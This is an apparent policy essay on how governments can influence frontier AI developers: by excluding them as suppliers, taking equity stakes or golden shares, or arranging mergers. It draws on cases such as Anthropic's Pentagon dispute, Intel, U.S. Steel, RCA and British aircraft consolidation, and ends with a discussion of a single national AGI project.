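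Michael offered two pieces of evidence for this worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander can't plan around a call in the middle of an operation the way they can around a fixed limit. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

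Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in military decisions. It had offered contract language disclaiming any right to veto lawful operations, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the military's use of Claude in the operation Michael cited. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. On this view, Anthropic was selling a product on stated terms, and a buyer who disliked them could go elsewhere. A company's consent to a contract means very little if the state can punish it for the terms it sets.

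The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude and a reasonable basis for keeping it out of systems that contractors build for the Pentagon, since a buyer may specify what goes into its products. But it does not justify Hegseth's wider order. A company that makes both missiles and washing machines can use Claude to answer questions about the washing machines without giving Anthropic any say over the missiles. Thayer himself accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

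### Exclusion as a means of control

Excluding a company penalizes it but gives the state no right to make its decisions. Anthropic kept both restrictions, and the Pentagon got no new right to direct how anyone used Claude. By contrast, a compelled order would have given the Pentagon the service whether or not Anthropic agreed. Lin pointed out that Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

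The penalty can be far larger than the state's own purchases. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to ask how the measures would affect them.

Cedar could safely refuse the state when only $300 million was at stake. But if companies that also sell to the military provided another 30 percent of its revenue, an order like Hegseth's would raise the cost of refusing to $3.3 billion. Cedar would then lose less by giving in, which would cost it $500 million. Private customers therefore protect a developer only if they don't depend on the state themselves. The same is true of suppliers. Amazon and Google provide Anthropic with computing and also sell cloud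 services to the Pentagon, so Hegseth's order, read literally, would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Anthropic had enough private business to refuse the Pentagon and keep growing. In the first half of 2026 it took in more cash than it spent. That is good evidence that a developer can survive losing a government contract, but weaker evidence that it could survive a full boycott, because Lin blocked the widest measures within a month. The Commerce Department's June order restricting access to the Fable 5 model itself got Anthropic to negotiate much faster.

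Even a narrow exclusion can affect uses it doesn't cover. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for payroll might stop using it to avoid having to prove where it runs.

Exclusion may also affect other developers more than the one it punishes. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A developer closer to Dogwood's position would find that threat much harder to ignore.

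Cutting off a developer also hurts the state, which loses access to the product. In April, weeks after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos. The press reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

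## Equity stakes and golden shares

A state that buys shares in a company keeps its rights as a shareholder until it sells, which may be decades later, whereas a customer has influence only while it keeps buying. How much control those rights give depends on the kind of share as well as the number, so a state could spend tens of billions of dollars on shares in an AI developer and still have no say in what the developer does.

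### Profits and votes

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Shareholders receive their part of the profits as dividends, or as a higher price when they sell. They vote on a few large questions, such as a merger, and elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive. They don't vote on which models to train or when to release them.

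Companies can issue non-voting stock, which pays its holder but gives no say in decisions, or a golden share, which gives a veto but typically pays nothing. A state can also collect money without owning any stock. For example, Nvidia and AMD have to pay the US government a percentage of their AI chip sales in China, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

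A state that seeks voting power in a company usually gains it in steps. A passive stake gives the state little beyond a financial return. A board seat gives it one vote among perhaps nine and early knowledge of the company's plans, but a director normally has a legal duty to the company, not to the ministry that chose them. A blocking minority can stop decisions that need more than a simple majority. German law requires three quarters of the shares represented at a meeting to approve a change to a company's constitution, so a holder of just over a quarter can always prevent one. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a simple majority is generally enough, and a smaller holder gets a veto only if the company's charter provides one. A majority holder can elect the board and, through it, replace the management.

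### What a block of votes is worth

Voting power doesn't rise in proportion to the size of a stake. Suppose three shareholders hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of the votes, and a decision needs more than half. No shareholder can win alone, but any two can win together, so all three have equal power. If one of them reaches 50.1 percent, it wins every vote by itself, and the other two can't change the result.

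The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how often a holder's departure would turn a winning group into a losing one. It gives each of the three holders a third of the power in the first case and gives all of it to the majority holder in the second.

Power also depends on the winning threshold. If the same three shareholders needed two thirds of the votes, the two largest would be the only pair that could win. Each would have a veto, and the holder of 25 percent would have no power.

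A state with 5 percent could be decisive or irrelevant, depending on how the other shares are divided. If two rivals held 48 and 47 percent, the state would have as much power as either, because any two of the three could form a majority. At a company with thousands of small shareholders, a somewhat larger stake can come close to control. If a state holds 20 percent and the owners of 60 percent of the other shares vote, the state needs only about 30 percent of those other votes for a majority.

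### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only one of them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
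| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1 percent on almost everything |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees | No | Only on specified protections |

Issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' share. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their holding company for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

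The trust and the founders choose every director between them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so its power comes mainly from choosing directors. The trust's share also entitles it to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

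Public shareholders are in the position of the 49.9 percent in the example above. According to Anthropic's filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Anthropic sold about 313 million non-voting Class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, at $83 each, the same price the public paid for shares with votes (Anthropic, 2026). The equal price suggests that the votes were worth very little, although the partners also gave up little resale value, because a Class N share becomes a Class A share if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

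### What 5 percent of Anthropic would cost and decide

The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). At that price, 5 percent of the company would cost a state $75 billion, about three times NASA's annual budget, and buying so much would push the price up. If Anthropic issued new shares instead, the state would need one for every nineteen existing shares, at a cost of about $79 billion, and the money would go to Anthropic. If the company gave the new shares away, taxpayers would pay nothing, but every other shareholder's part of the company would shrink by a twentieth.

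The stake would decide nothing if it were Class N stock. If it were Class A stock, it would carry a few percent of the total vote but could not change the outcome while the founders agree, because they can win without anyone else. If the founders were deadlocked, their 50.1 percent would be split in the same proportions as the Class A vote, which would double the stake's weight. The stake might then matter in a close vote, but a state could hardly count on that.

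The single share held by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no economic value but elects most of the board, so a state seeking to control Anthropic would want it far more than $75 billion of Class A stock.

A small stake would give the state about as little control over the other two American frontier developers. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the company's directors since a restructuring in October 2025. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

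### The American stake in Intel

The US government's best-known recent stake is in the chipmaker Intel. On 22 August 2025, Intel signed an agreement with the Commerce Department under which the government would buy 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, for about $8.9 billion (Intel, 2025). Intel's shares closed that day at $24.80, so the agreed price was about 17 percent below the market price.

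The US government bought nearly 10% of Intel with $8.9 billion in grants it had already promised the company. Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) reports that the grants came from the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, and a programme for secure military chips. Intel had expected to receive this money without giving up stock. In return for the stake, the government dropped the profit-sharing terms attached to an earlier $2.2 billion of grants.

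The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information. It has also promised to vote with the board on shareholder questions, with limited exceptions. This weakens Intel's other shareholders more than it empowers the state. If the owners of 70 percent of the other shares vote on a question the promise covers, the board's opponents need 58 percent of those votes to win, because the government's 9.9 percent stake backs the board. Intel warned investors that the stake reduced their voting and governance rights, according to TechRepublic.

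The deal also included a warrant, an option that lets the government buy roughly another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share within five years. The government can use it only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The warrant penalizes Intel for selling control of that business but, unlike a veto, doesn't prevent the sale. If Intel shares were trading at $40 when it sold control, the government could buy stock at half price, at the expense of the other shareholders.

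Intel's terms give the state a claim on profits and almost nothing else on the grid of decisions and rights. But the government had also put a lot of informal pressure on Intel. On 7 August, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan met Trump four days later, the company agreed to the deal that month, and Tan kept his job. The government had influence over Intel before it held shares, and its promise to vote with the board does nothing to limit that influence.

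### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The government got much more control over U.S. Steel without buying anything. In June 2025, Japan's Nippon Steel acquired the company for more than $14 billion. Trump could have blocked the purchase on national security grounds, and Spotlight PA (2025) reports that Nippon raised its investment commitments and added a golden share because of that risk.

The golden share lets the government appoint and remove one independent director, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains. U.S. Steel also needs the government's consent for:

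- cutting the capital investments that Nippon promised, which come to about $11 billion by 2028
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- moving its legal home outside the United States
- transferring production or jobs abroad
- making a material acquisition of a competing American business
- certain decisions about closing or idling American plants
- certain decisions about trade, labour and buying materials from abroad.

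These consent rights belong to Trump by name, or to a person he designates, while he is president, and pass to federal agencies when he leaves office, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. In a November 2025 letter (White House, 2025), Trump designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise them, and used his right to appoint a director.

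In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to block the plan, and U.S. Steel dropped it without a formal veto.

On the grid, most of these rights are vetoes, but some come close to orders. If a company has promised to spend $11 billion and needs the state's consent to spend less, it has to spend the full amount unless the state agrees. A golden share in Alder, one of the invented AI developers from earlier sections, could similarly require state consent before Alder cut its safety staff below an agreed number, moved its model weights abroad or let anyone download them. Alder's owners would keep the residual control right over everything else.

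### China's special management shares

Chinese state bodies have obtained rights inside technology companies by buying tiny stakes in subsidiaries that hold important licences. In April 2021, an investor partly owned by a fund under China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, for about 2 million yuan (roughly $300,000). The subsidiary holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose an official who had worked on internet content.

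A year earlier, a similar investor had paid about 10.7 million yuan for 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of Weibo, a social network. Weibo told its American shareholders that the investor could appoint a director and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. In January 2023, the regulator's fund also took 1 percent of a media subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen AI models.

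A state with one percent of the votes cannot outvote a majority owner, so any control must come from the board seat and the vetoes. The low price suggests that neither side treated these as ordinary investments. The state's right over content at Weibo is much like a right to decide which uses of an AI model to allow, and the same terms at an AI company could cover what a chatbot may say.

It's less clear how much these shares add to the Chinese state's existing power. Officials can order a platform to delete a post or suspend an app without owning a stake in it. A state-appointed director can also object before the company publishes anything, and learns about plans that a regulator might not discover until much later. But if ByteDance would have complied with an informal request anyway, the stake may mostly formalize influence the state already had.

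### Limits in European law

European governments often kept golden shares when they privatized companies, and the European Commission challenged many of them in the EU's Court of Justice. EU law protects the free movement of capital between member states. A government veto can discourage investors from other countries, so the court allows one only if it serves an important public interest and goes no further than necessary.

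In June 2002, the European Court of Justice struck down France's golden share in Elf-Aquitaine, an oil company. Investors needed the economics minister's approval before their stake passed a tenth, a fifth or a third of the shares or votes, and the minister could block sales of important assets. The court accepted that securing the oil supply was a legitimate aim. But France had set no precise criteria for refusing approval, so investors couldn't tell when the minister would use the power.

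On the same day, the court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could object to certain decisions only after the companies had made them, and only if the decisions threatened national energy policy. The minister had to object within a short deadline and give reasons, and the companies could appeal to a court.

A year later the court ruled against the British golden share in the airport operator BAA, which required the government's consent to sell certain airports. BAA also limited any shareholder to 15 percent of the votes. The British government argued that these were merely terms of a private company's constitution, but the court rejected this because the state had approved that constitution as a public authority.

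A German law capped any Volkswagen shareholder's votes at 20 percent and required more than 80 percent of votes for important decisions, so the state of Lower Saxony could block them with its stake of about 20 percent. In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against this combination and against the federal and state governments' right to board seats. Germany repealed the cap and the right to board seats but kept the 80 percent rule. The court accepted the change in 2013, so Lower Saxony still has its veto.

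These rulings would matter if France wanted a golden share in Mistral, its leading AI developer. A veto over anything "contrary to the national interest" would probably fail. France would have a better chance with a right to object to a sale that would put Mistral's unreleased weights under foreign control, if it had to give reasons and act within three weeks. The court objected to the French veto over Elf for much the same reason that people object to a vague licence for releasing AI models. American law has no equivalent rule on the movement of capital, and U.S. Steel agreed to its terms by contract.

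### Proposals for AI companies

In June 2026, Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss public stakes. He mentioned "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) attributes its account of the 5 percent stake in OpenAI to a Financial Times report. The stake was part of a wider idea. As Moon describes it, Altman would have every leading AI company contribute the same share to American sovereign funds. No company had announced such a transfer by early December.

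Anthropic has put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of its stock, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund could share some of the company's gains with the public without giving the government any shares.

India's government may also become a shareholder in Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up it chose in April 2025 to build a national language model with subsidized access to computing. A stake in Sarvam would cost far less than one in Anthropic and might bring more influence, because the company would struggle to replace the subsidized computing.

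Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed by far the largest stake. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax, paid in newly issued stock, to give a public fund 50 percent of every class of a company's shares. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI models above a certain size, AI data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. If a company later issued more stock, the fund would receive enough to keep its 50 percent. Google and other companies that combine AI with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

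A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety and other public goals ahead of shareholders' financial interests without being liable for it. The president would appoint the commissioners for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, but a party that held both chambers would draw up every list.

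A literal application would have strange results at Anthropic, which would have to issue a second founders' share and a second trust share, both to the public fund. The fund would then hold half of the founders' 50.1 percent of the general vote and half of the Class A shareholders' 49.9 percent, or exactly half in total. It couldn't win alone, but nobody could win without it, and any other voting shareholder could give it a majority. In elections for most of the board, the fund and the trust would have one share each, so neither could outvote the other.

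The bill would also let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. At the offer price, half of Anthropic would be worth $750 billion, and 5 percent of that is $37.5 billion. To pay the fund that much, Anthropic would have to pay all its shareholders a total of $75 billion, more than twice the $33.2 billion of revenue that Oreskovic reports for the first nine months of 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable.

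In June, Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It had not passed by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Public return and public legitimacy

The two main arguments for a public stake support different kinds of share. The first is that the public helped create the value of AI companies. Sanders's bill notes that these companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism, code and conversations from millions of people. If this contribution justifies a payment, either non-voting stock or a tax would provide it. Amodei suggested a tax in June to finance income support if AI displaces many workers.

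The other argument is about who should decide. Senator Sanders objects in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that a handful of wealthy owners would otherwise determine how AI changes human life. That calls for votes or vetoes, which the public could have without owning half of the profits. A licensing law could also let the government block decisions, but only those that Congress wrote into it, whereas a director can take up any matter that comes before the board. This is the best case for adding voting stock to regulation, provided the public has reason to trust the people who vote the shares.

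### A regulator with shares

A state that owns part of a company loses money when it restricts that company. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on reviews of foreign investment, told S&P Global that it was not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews. Abdullahi (2026) says in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that the OpenAI proposal raises the same concern.

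Suppose delaying a dangerous model would reduce its developer's value by $60 billion. A public fund with 5 percent would lose $3 billion, and one with 50 percent would lose $30 billion. Officials who knew this might be slower to order the delay. They could also be too harsh, for example by threatening to block a release unless the developer gave the fund more stock.

But the government already profits from the companies it regulates, because it taxes them. If the $60 billion is entirely lost after-tax profit, the Treasury would lose about $16 billion in future revenue at the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate, even if it owned no shares. A 5 percent stake would increase the government's financial interest in the release by about a fifth, so it would add to an existing conflict of interest rather than create one. A 50 percent stake would nearly triple the government's interest.

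The more serious problem with a small stake is favouritism. The corporate tax applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike, but if the government owned part of OpenAI alone, it would gain when a customer left Anthropic for OpenAI. It could also influence that choice through contracts and release decisions. Equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman suggested, would remove most of this incentive, but would still give the government a reason to protect the established developers from newcomers and free open-weight models.

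Kalash recommends a separate fund without votes or board seats, which would help, especially if the officials who reviewed models had no part in managing it. The fund wouldn't satisfy Sanders, who wants the public to be able to block decisions.

### Whether small stakes harm companies

The government's stake in Intel did the company no obvious harm through the end of 2025, although some opponents of state ownership expect even a small stake to damage a company because politicians will sooner or later interfere. Intel's shares rose from $24.80 on the day of the deal to about $37 at the end of the year. The government's money doesn't explain all of that gain, since Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in September and the whole chip industry was rising.

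Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a better test because it holds so many stakes. On average, it owns about 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies, including most of the large technology firms. Nobody has shown that these companies generally do worse because the fund owns part of them. The fund votes its shares and criticizes boards, but it spreads its money too widely for Norwegian ministers to run any of the companies.

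Broader evidence is less favourable. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) examines about a thousand stock purchases by sovereign wealth funds. Share prices rose when the funds announced their investments, but by less than after comparable private investments, and the companies' profitability and sales growth fell over the following three years. The gap in share-price gains was larger when a fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Political interference could explain this pattern, but so could governments taking board seats mainly in companies they already expect to have trouble. The study tried to account for how the funds chose their targets.

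Golden shares may harm corporate governance more than ordinary government shareholdings do. *Government Ownership and Corporate Governance* (Borisova et al., 2012) compared 373 companies in fourteen EU countries. Government ownership was associated with weaker governance in civil law countries, such as France, and stronger governance in common law countries, such as Britain. Golden shares were associated with especially weak governance. The study didn't measure whether the companies made good products, so it can't show how a golden share would affect an AI developer's research.

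A passive government stake of a few percent seems mostly harmless to the company. Much of the danger comes from the rights attached to a stake. The U.S. government had no money in U.S. Steel, but its single golden share was enough to keep the company processing steel at its Granite City plant, where it had planned to stop.

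## Mergers arranged or forced by the state

Shares and vetoes give a state power inside a particular company. A state can also steer several developers into a merger, which leaves officials with fewer boards to deal with and does not require the government to own any shares.

In a state-brokered merger, officials propose the combination or make it a condition of something the companies need. In a merger that the state merely permits, the companies choose their own partners and officials only review the deal. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) describes this kind of review for American arms makers. The Pentagon assesses how a deal would affect competition and military supply and advises the antitrust agency in charge, which can seek to block the deal or have the companies sell parts of the business.

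When officials only hint that they want a merger, it is harder to tell whether the state arranged it or the companies chose it themselves. One test is whether the same companies would have merged if the government had said nothing.

### How a government brings companies together

A government that is an industry's dominant customer can push companies across that industry to merge by offering its next contract only to those that combine. A company that refuses loses the contract to a larger rival.

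The state can use financial pressure to bring about a merger faster when a company is in debt. It can offer a loan on condition that the company merges, or tell banks it controls not to renew an existing loan. A company with as much cash as Anthropic could ignore this pressure.

Relief from competition law helps when companies already want to cooperate but fear an antitrust suit. The part of the Defense Production Act that Trump's June finding was based on gives companies a defence against such suits if they join a government-approved voluntary agreement. The defence covers cooperation short of a full merger.

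Governments can also promote a patent pool, in which companies license their patents to each other. If several companies each hold a patent on a necessary part of a product, none can legally make it without such licenses. The pool can then deal with outsiders much as a single company would. AI developers protect their training methods mainly by secrecy, so the nearest equivalent would be an agreement to share those methods.

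A state that owns companies can merge them itself. In 2015 the Chinese government combined its two big train makers, CNR and CSR, which had been underbidding each other abroad. Bankruptcy can also let a state merge companies, as when Congress combined several failed American railways into Conrail in the 1970s.

### The US Navy and RCA

In early 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell 24 Alexanderson alternators, powerful long-distance radio transmitters, to the British Marconi company for about $3 million. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and the US Navy didn't want it to dominate radio too. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) recounts that two naval officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's directors in April and appealed to their patriotism. The directors broke off the sale. They had spent over $1 million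 developing a machine that now had no customer, so they agreed to look into founding an American radio company to use it.

Owen Young, who led the talks for General Electric, wanted a government charter granting the new company a monopoly, and the Navy helped draft one. But Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, who preferred government ownership, put off signing it, and General Electric went ahead without one. It bought out the British shareholders in Marconi's American subsidiary, who sold partly because they thought Congress might ban foreign control of American stations. In October 1919 General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which took over the subsidiary's business.

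The government owned no part of RCA, but the company's articles required its directors to be US citizens, limited foreigners to 20 percent of the voted stock, and let the government take part in its affairs as far as the directors allowed. Bullard attended almost every board meeting as the Navy's representative.

In January 1920 the Navy also urged General Electric and the telephone company AT&T to settle a patent deadlock over the vacuum tube, an essential radio part. They signed an agreement in July, and General Electric became the only legal maker of the three-element tube for public sale. RCA, which sold the tubes, refused to supply them to competing radio operators or to shipowners who didn't take its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper complained that RCA's staff had begun telling the Navy what its equipment could contain.

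In December 1921 Hooper, who had done as much as anyone to create RCA, told a senator that "monopoly is a very bad thing". By then the Navy was backing a rival, Federal Telegraph, for a radio link to China. Nine months later, RCA and Federal formed a joint company to build the Chinese stations, with RCA holding 70 percent. The Navy had the American ownership it wanted, but it had lost most of its choice of supplier and had little say over how RCA used its position.

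The Justice Department sued over the patent pool in 1930, and the companies settled to avoid a long trial, according to Time's *Big Pool Punned*. The settlement, *United States v. Radio Corporation of America et al* (1932), made General Electric and its partner Westinghouse give up their RCA shares and board seats. It also ended the exclusive terms of the patent agreements, including the one the Navy had requested.

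### The British aircraft groups

British aircraft makers depended on the state for much of their business, and in 1957 the government sharply cut its plans for military aircraft. *The Aircraft Industry* (1957), a secret memorandum from the Minister of Supply to the cabinet, recommended using the government's "power both of persuasion and of contracts" to make the companies fewer and larger. It argued that the companies needed more money, technical resources and overseas salesmen to compete with American manufacturers, which had a much bigger home market.

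The main inducement to merge was a contract for a new strike aircraft, the TSR-2. According to BAE Systems' *BAC TSR-2*, the government would award it only to a consortium. Vickers won the contract in January 1959, with English Electric as subcontractor. In 1960 the two companies combined their aircraft businesses with those of Bristol and Hunting to form the British Aircraft Corporation, and most of the other large manufacturers joined Hawker Siddeley.

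The Minister of Aviation, Duncan Sandys, told Parliament in February 1960 that he had suggested the industry form five groups: two for airframes and guided weapons, two for engines and one for helicopters. According to Hansard (1960), he promised to concentrate government orders on these groups and to help pay for promising civil aircraft, but he ruled out buying shares. By March he had told the groups which kinds of project he would support and on what terms, so the mergers gave a single minister considerable influence over the industry's plans. Handley Page, a long-established bomber maker that stayed out of the groups, had collapsed by 1970.

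British ministers kept two airframe groups and two engine groups so that each would have a competitor. Hayward, in *Britain and the Political Economy of European Military Aerospace Collaboration, 1960–2023*, argues that this achieved little because in practice the state gave the groups work in turn. In 1966 Rolls-Royce bought the other engine group, which ended even nominal competition in engines.

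A new government cancelled the TSR-2 in April 1965, after only one had flown, and chose to buy American aircraft. The companies had merged partly to win a contract that lasted six years, and they had no way to make the state keep it. The state could still buy abroad, so having fewer suppliers at home hurt it less. In 1977 it nationalized both airframe groups and merged them into British Aerospace.

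### The Pentagon's dinner of 1993

In 1993 the US Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, and his deputy, William Perry, invited the heads of the largest defence contractors to dinner at the Pentagon. Norman Augustine, then head of Martin Marietta, recalls in WBUR's *The last supper* (2023) that none of the guests knew why they were there. Officials told them that fewer than half of the companies would survive the coming budget cuts. *The End of Merger Mania* (Kitfield, 1998) reports that the officials expected to support at most two suppliers in each part of the market, down from five or six.

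The Pentagon offered money to contractors that merged, but didn't choose their partners. In July 1993 John Deutch, a senior official, wrote a memo allowing contractors to bill the government for restructuring costs after a merger. He did not tell Congress, which found out by accident nine months later. *Merger Mania* (Korb 1996) reports that Lockheed Martin alone expected at least $1 billion.

The Department of Defense counts 51 aerospace and defence prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the Pentagon for major systems, before the consolidation of the 1990s and five after it. The number of American suppliers fell in most types of weapon:

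| Type | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The dinner probably did not cause all this. Mullins (2025), in *The Myths of the Last Supper*, points out that the number of companies supplying key defence sectors had already fallen by 67 percent between 1982 and 1987, while military budgets were mostly rising. Bush administration officials had also told executives in 1992 to expect mergers. Mullins cites research by Nayantara Hensel, who found that defence mergers tracked mergers in the wider economy more closely than they tracked military spending, and by Ryan Brady and Victoria Greenfield, who concluded that the industry would have consolidated with or without the Pentagon's approval. She accepts that officials may have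 sped up the process and helped some deals escape antitrust challenges. The state therefore seems to have encouraged and subsidized most of these mergers without forcing them.

The mergers' effect on cost is less clear than the fall in the number of contractors. Korb reports that government auditors found no evidence for the savings that contractors claimed from earlier mergers. But the Department of Defense says studies have found no strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices, though it worries about supply and innovation.

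Korb warned that the merged companies might be very hard for the political system to control. Lockheed Martin, after buying the electronics maker Loral, had 200,000 employees, plants in nearly every state and 40 percent of the Pentagon's procurement budget. Perry himself later regretted the outcome, describing it as "few large companies and less effective competition", according to ExecutiveBiz.

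### South Korea's "Big Deal"

After the 1997 Asian financial crisis, South Korean President Kim Dae-jung pressed the five largest chaebol, the family-controlled conglomerates that dominate the economy, to swap businesses so that fewer of them competed in each industry. All five signed a letter of intent in August 1998, but the three that made memory chips resisted giving up that business, according to The Register's *Korean chaebols to shrug off government demands* (1998).

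Newlands reported that LG agreed to sell its chip business to Hyundai only after government-controlled banks had refused it new credit and threatened to call in its existing loans. The state did not need to own LG to bring about the sale, because it controlled the lenders LG depended on. The government called the policy voluntary. The Financial Services Commission's *Agreement for the Restructuring of the Top 5 Chaebol* (December 1998) referred to swaps "proposed by the top 5 chaebol in accordance with a voluntary agreement".

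Hyundai paid LG $2.2 billion and expected the merger to cut costs by as much as $6 billion over five years. Tech Monitor reported that the other main swap, between Samsung's car business and Daewoo, collapsed. The enlarged chipmaker was renamed Hynix, and its creditors had to rescue it in 2001. SK, another of the five chaebol, took control in 2012, and SK Hynix is now a leading supplier of memory for AI chips. That success doesn't show that the forced merger was wise, because it came so much later and after so much outside help.

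The Korean state decided who would leave the chip business but gained no lasting right to control what Hyundai did with the business. It also lost little as a buyer, because it could still buy memory chips on the world market. The US Navy had no such market for radio tubes in 1920.

### A single frontier AI project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to reduce the risks if the government took direct control of such work. She takes no position on whether it should.

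She notes that the government might end rival projects without nationalizing any developer. On its face, the Defense Production Act lets the president place priority orders and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. A president could try to use this power to reserve for a single project the computing capacity that frontier training requires.

Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their owners, staff and existing models, but they couldn't train successors. Since free models follow only months behind, each company would soon have to join the project or leave the frontier. Much of the order could be addressed to the developers' cloud providers. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it is contested whether the act could feasibly be used this way, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

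#### The case for merging

A merger could reduce racing, in which developers cut back on testing for fear that a rival will release first. Suppose three developers are each deciding whether to test a new model for two more months. The extra tests would prevent accidents that would cost each developer $3 billion. A developer that waits alone loses $6 billion in sales, mostly to the other two, so it doesn't wait. If all three waited, each would lose only $1 billion in sales and come out $2 billion ahead. A merged company would wait, because it would have no domestic rival to lose customers to. A merger would reduce racing less if Moonshot or another foreign developer were close behind.

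A single project might also be easier to protect. If three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing their model weights to a spy in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for one developer with the same protection. But a spy who got into the merged project could take the methods of all three, and foreign intelligence services would concentrate on it. The merged project would also need several data centres, so there would still be multiple sites to guard.

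#### The case against

Centralizing AI development could reduce one danger while making others worse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with a light-touch approach much like today's. They rate the risk of misuse as low under a national project and high under the light-touch approach. But they rate the risks of war and of a lasting bad outcome, such as a stable authoritarian regime, as high under a national project and medium under the light-touch approach. They rate the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they favour an international halt over either course.

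A single project would also mean that if its managers misjudged a safety method, no other American developer would be trying a different one. Competition provides evidence for judging claims about a model, too. Anthropic disputed the government's case against Fable 5 partly by showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws.

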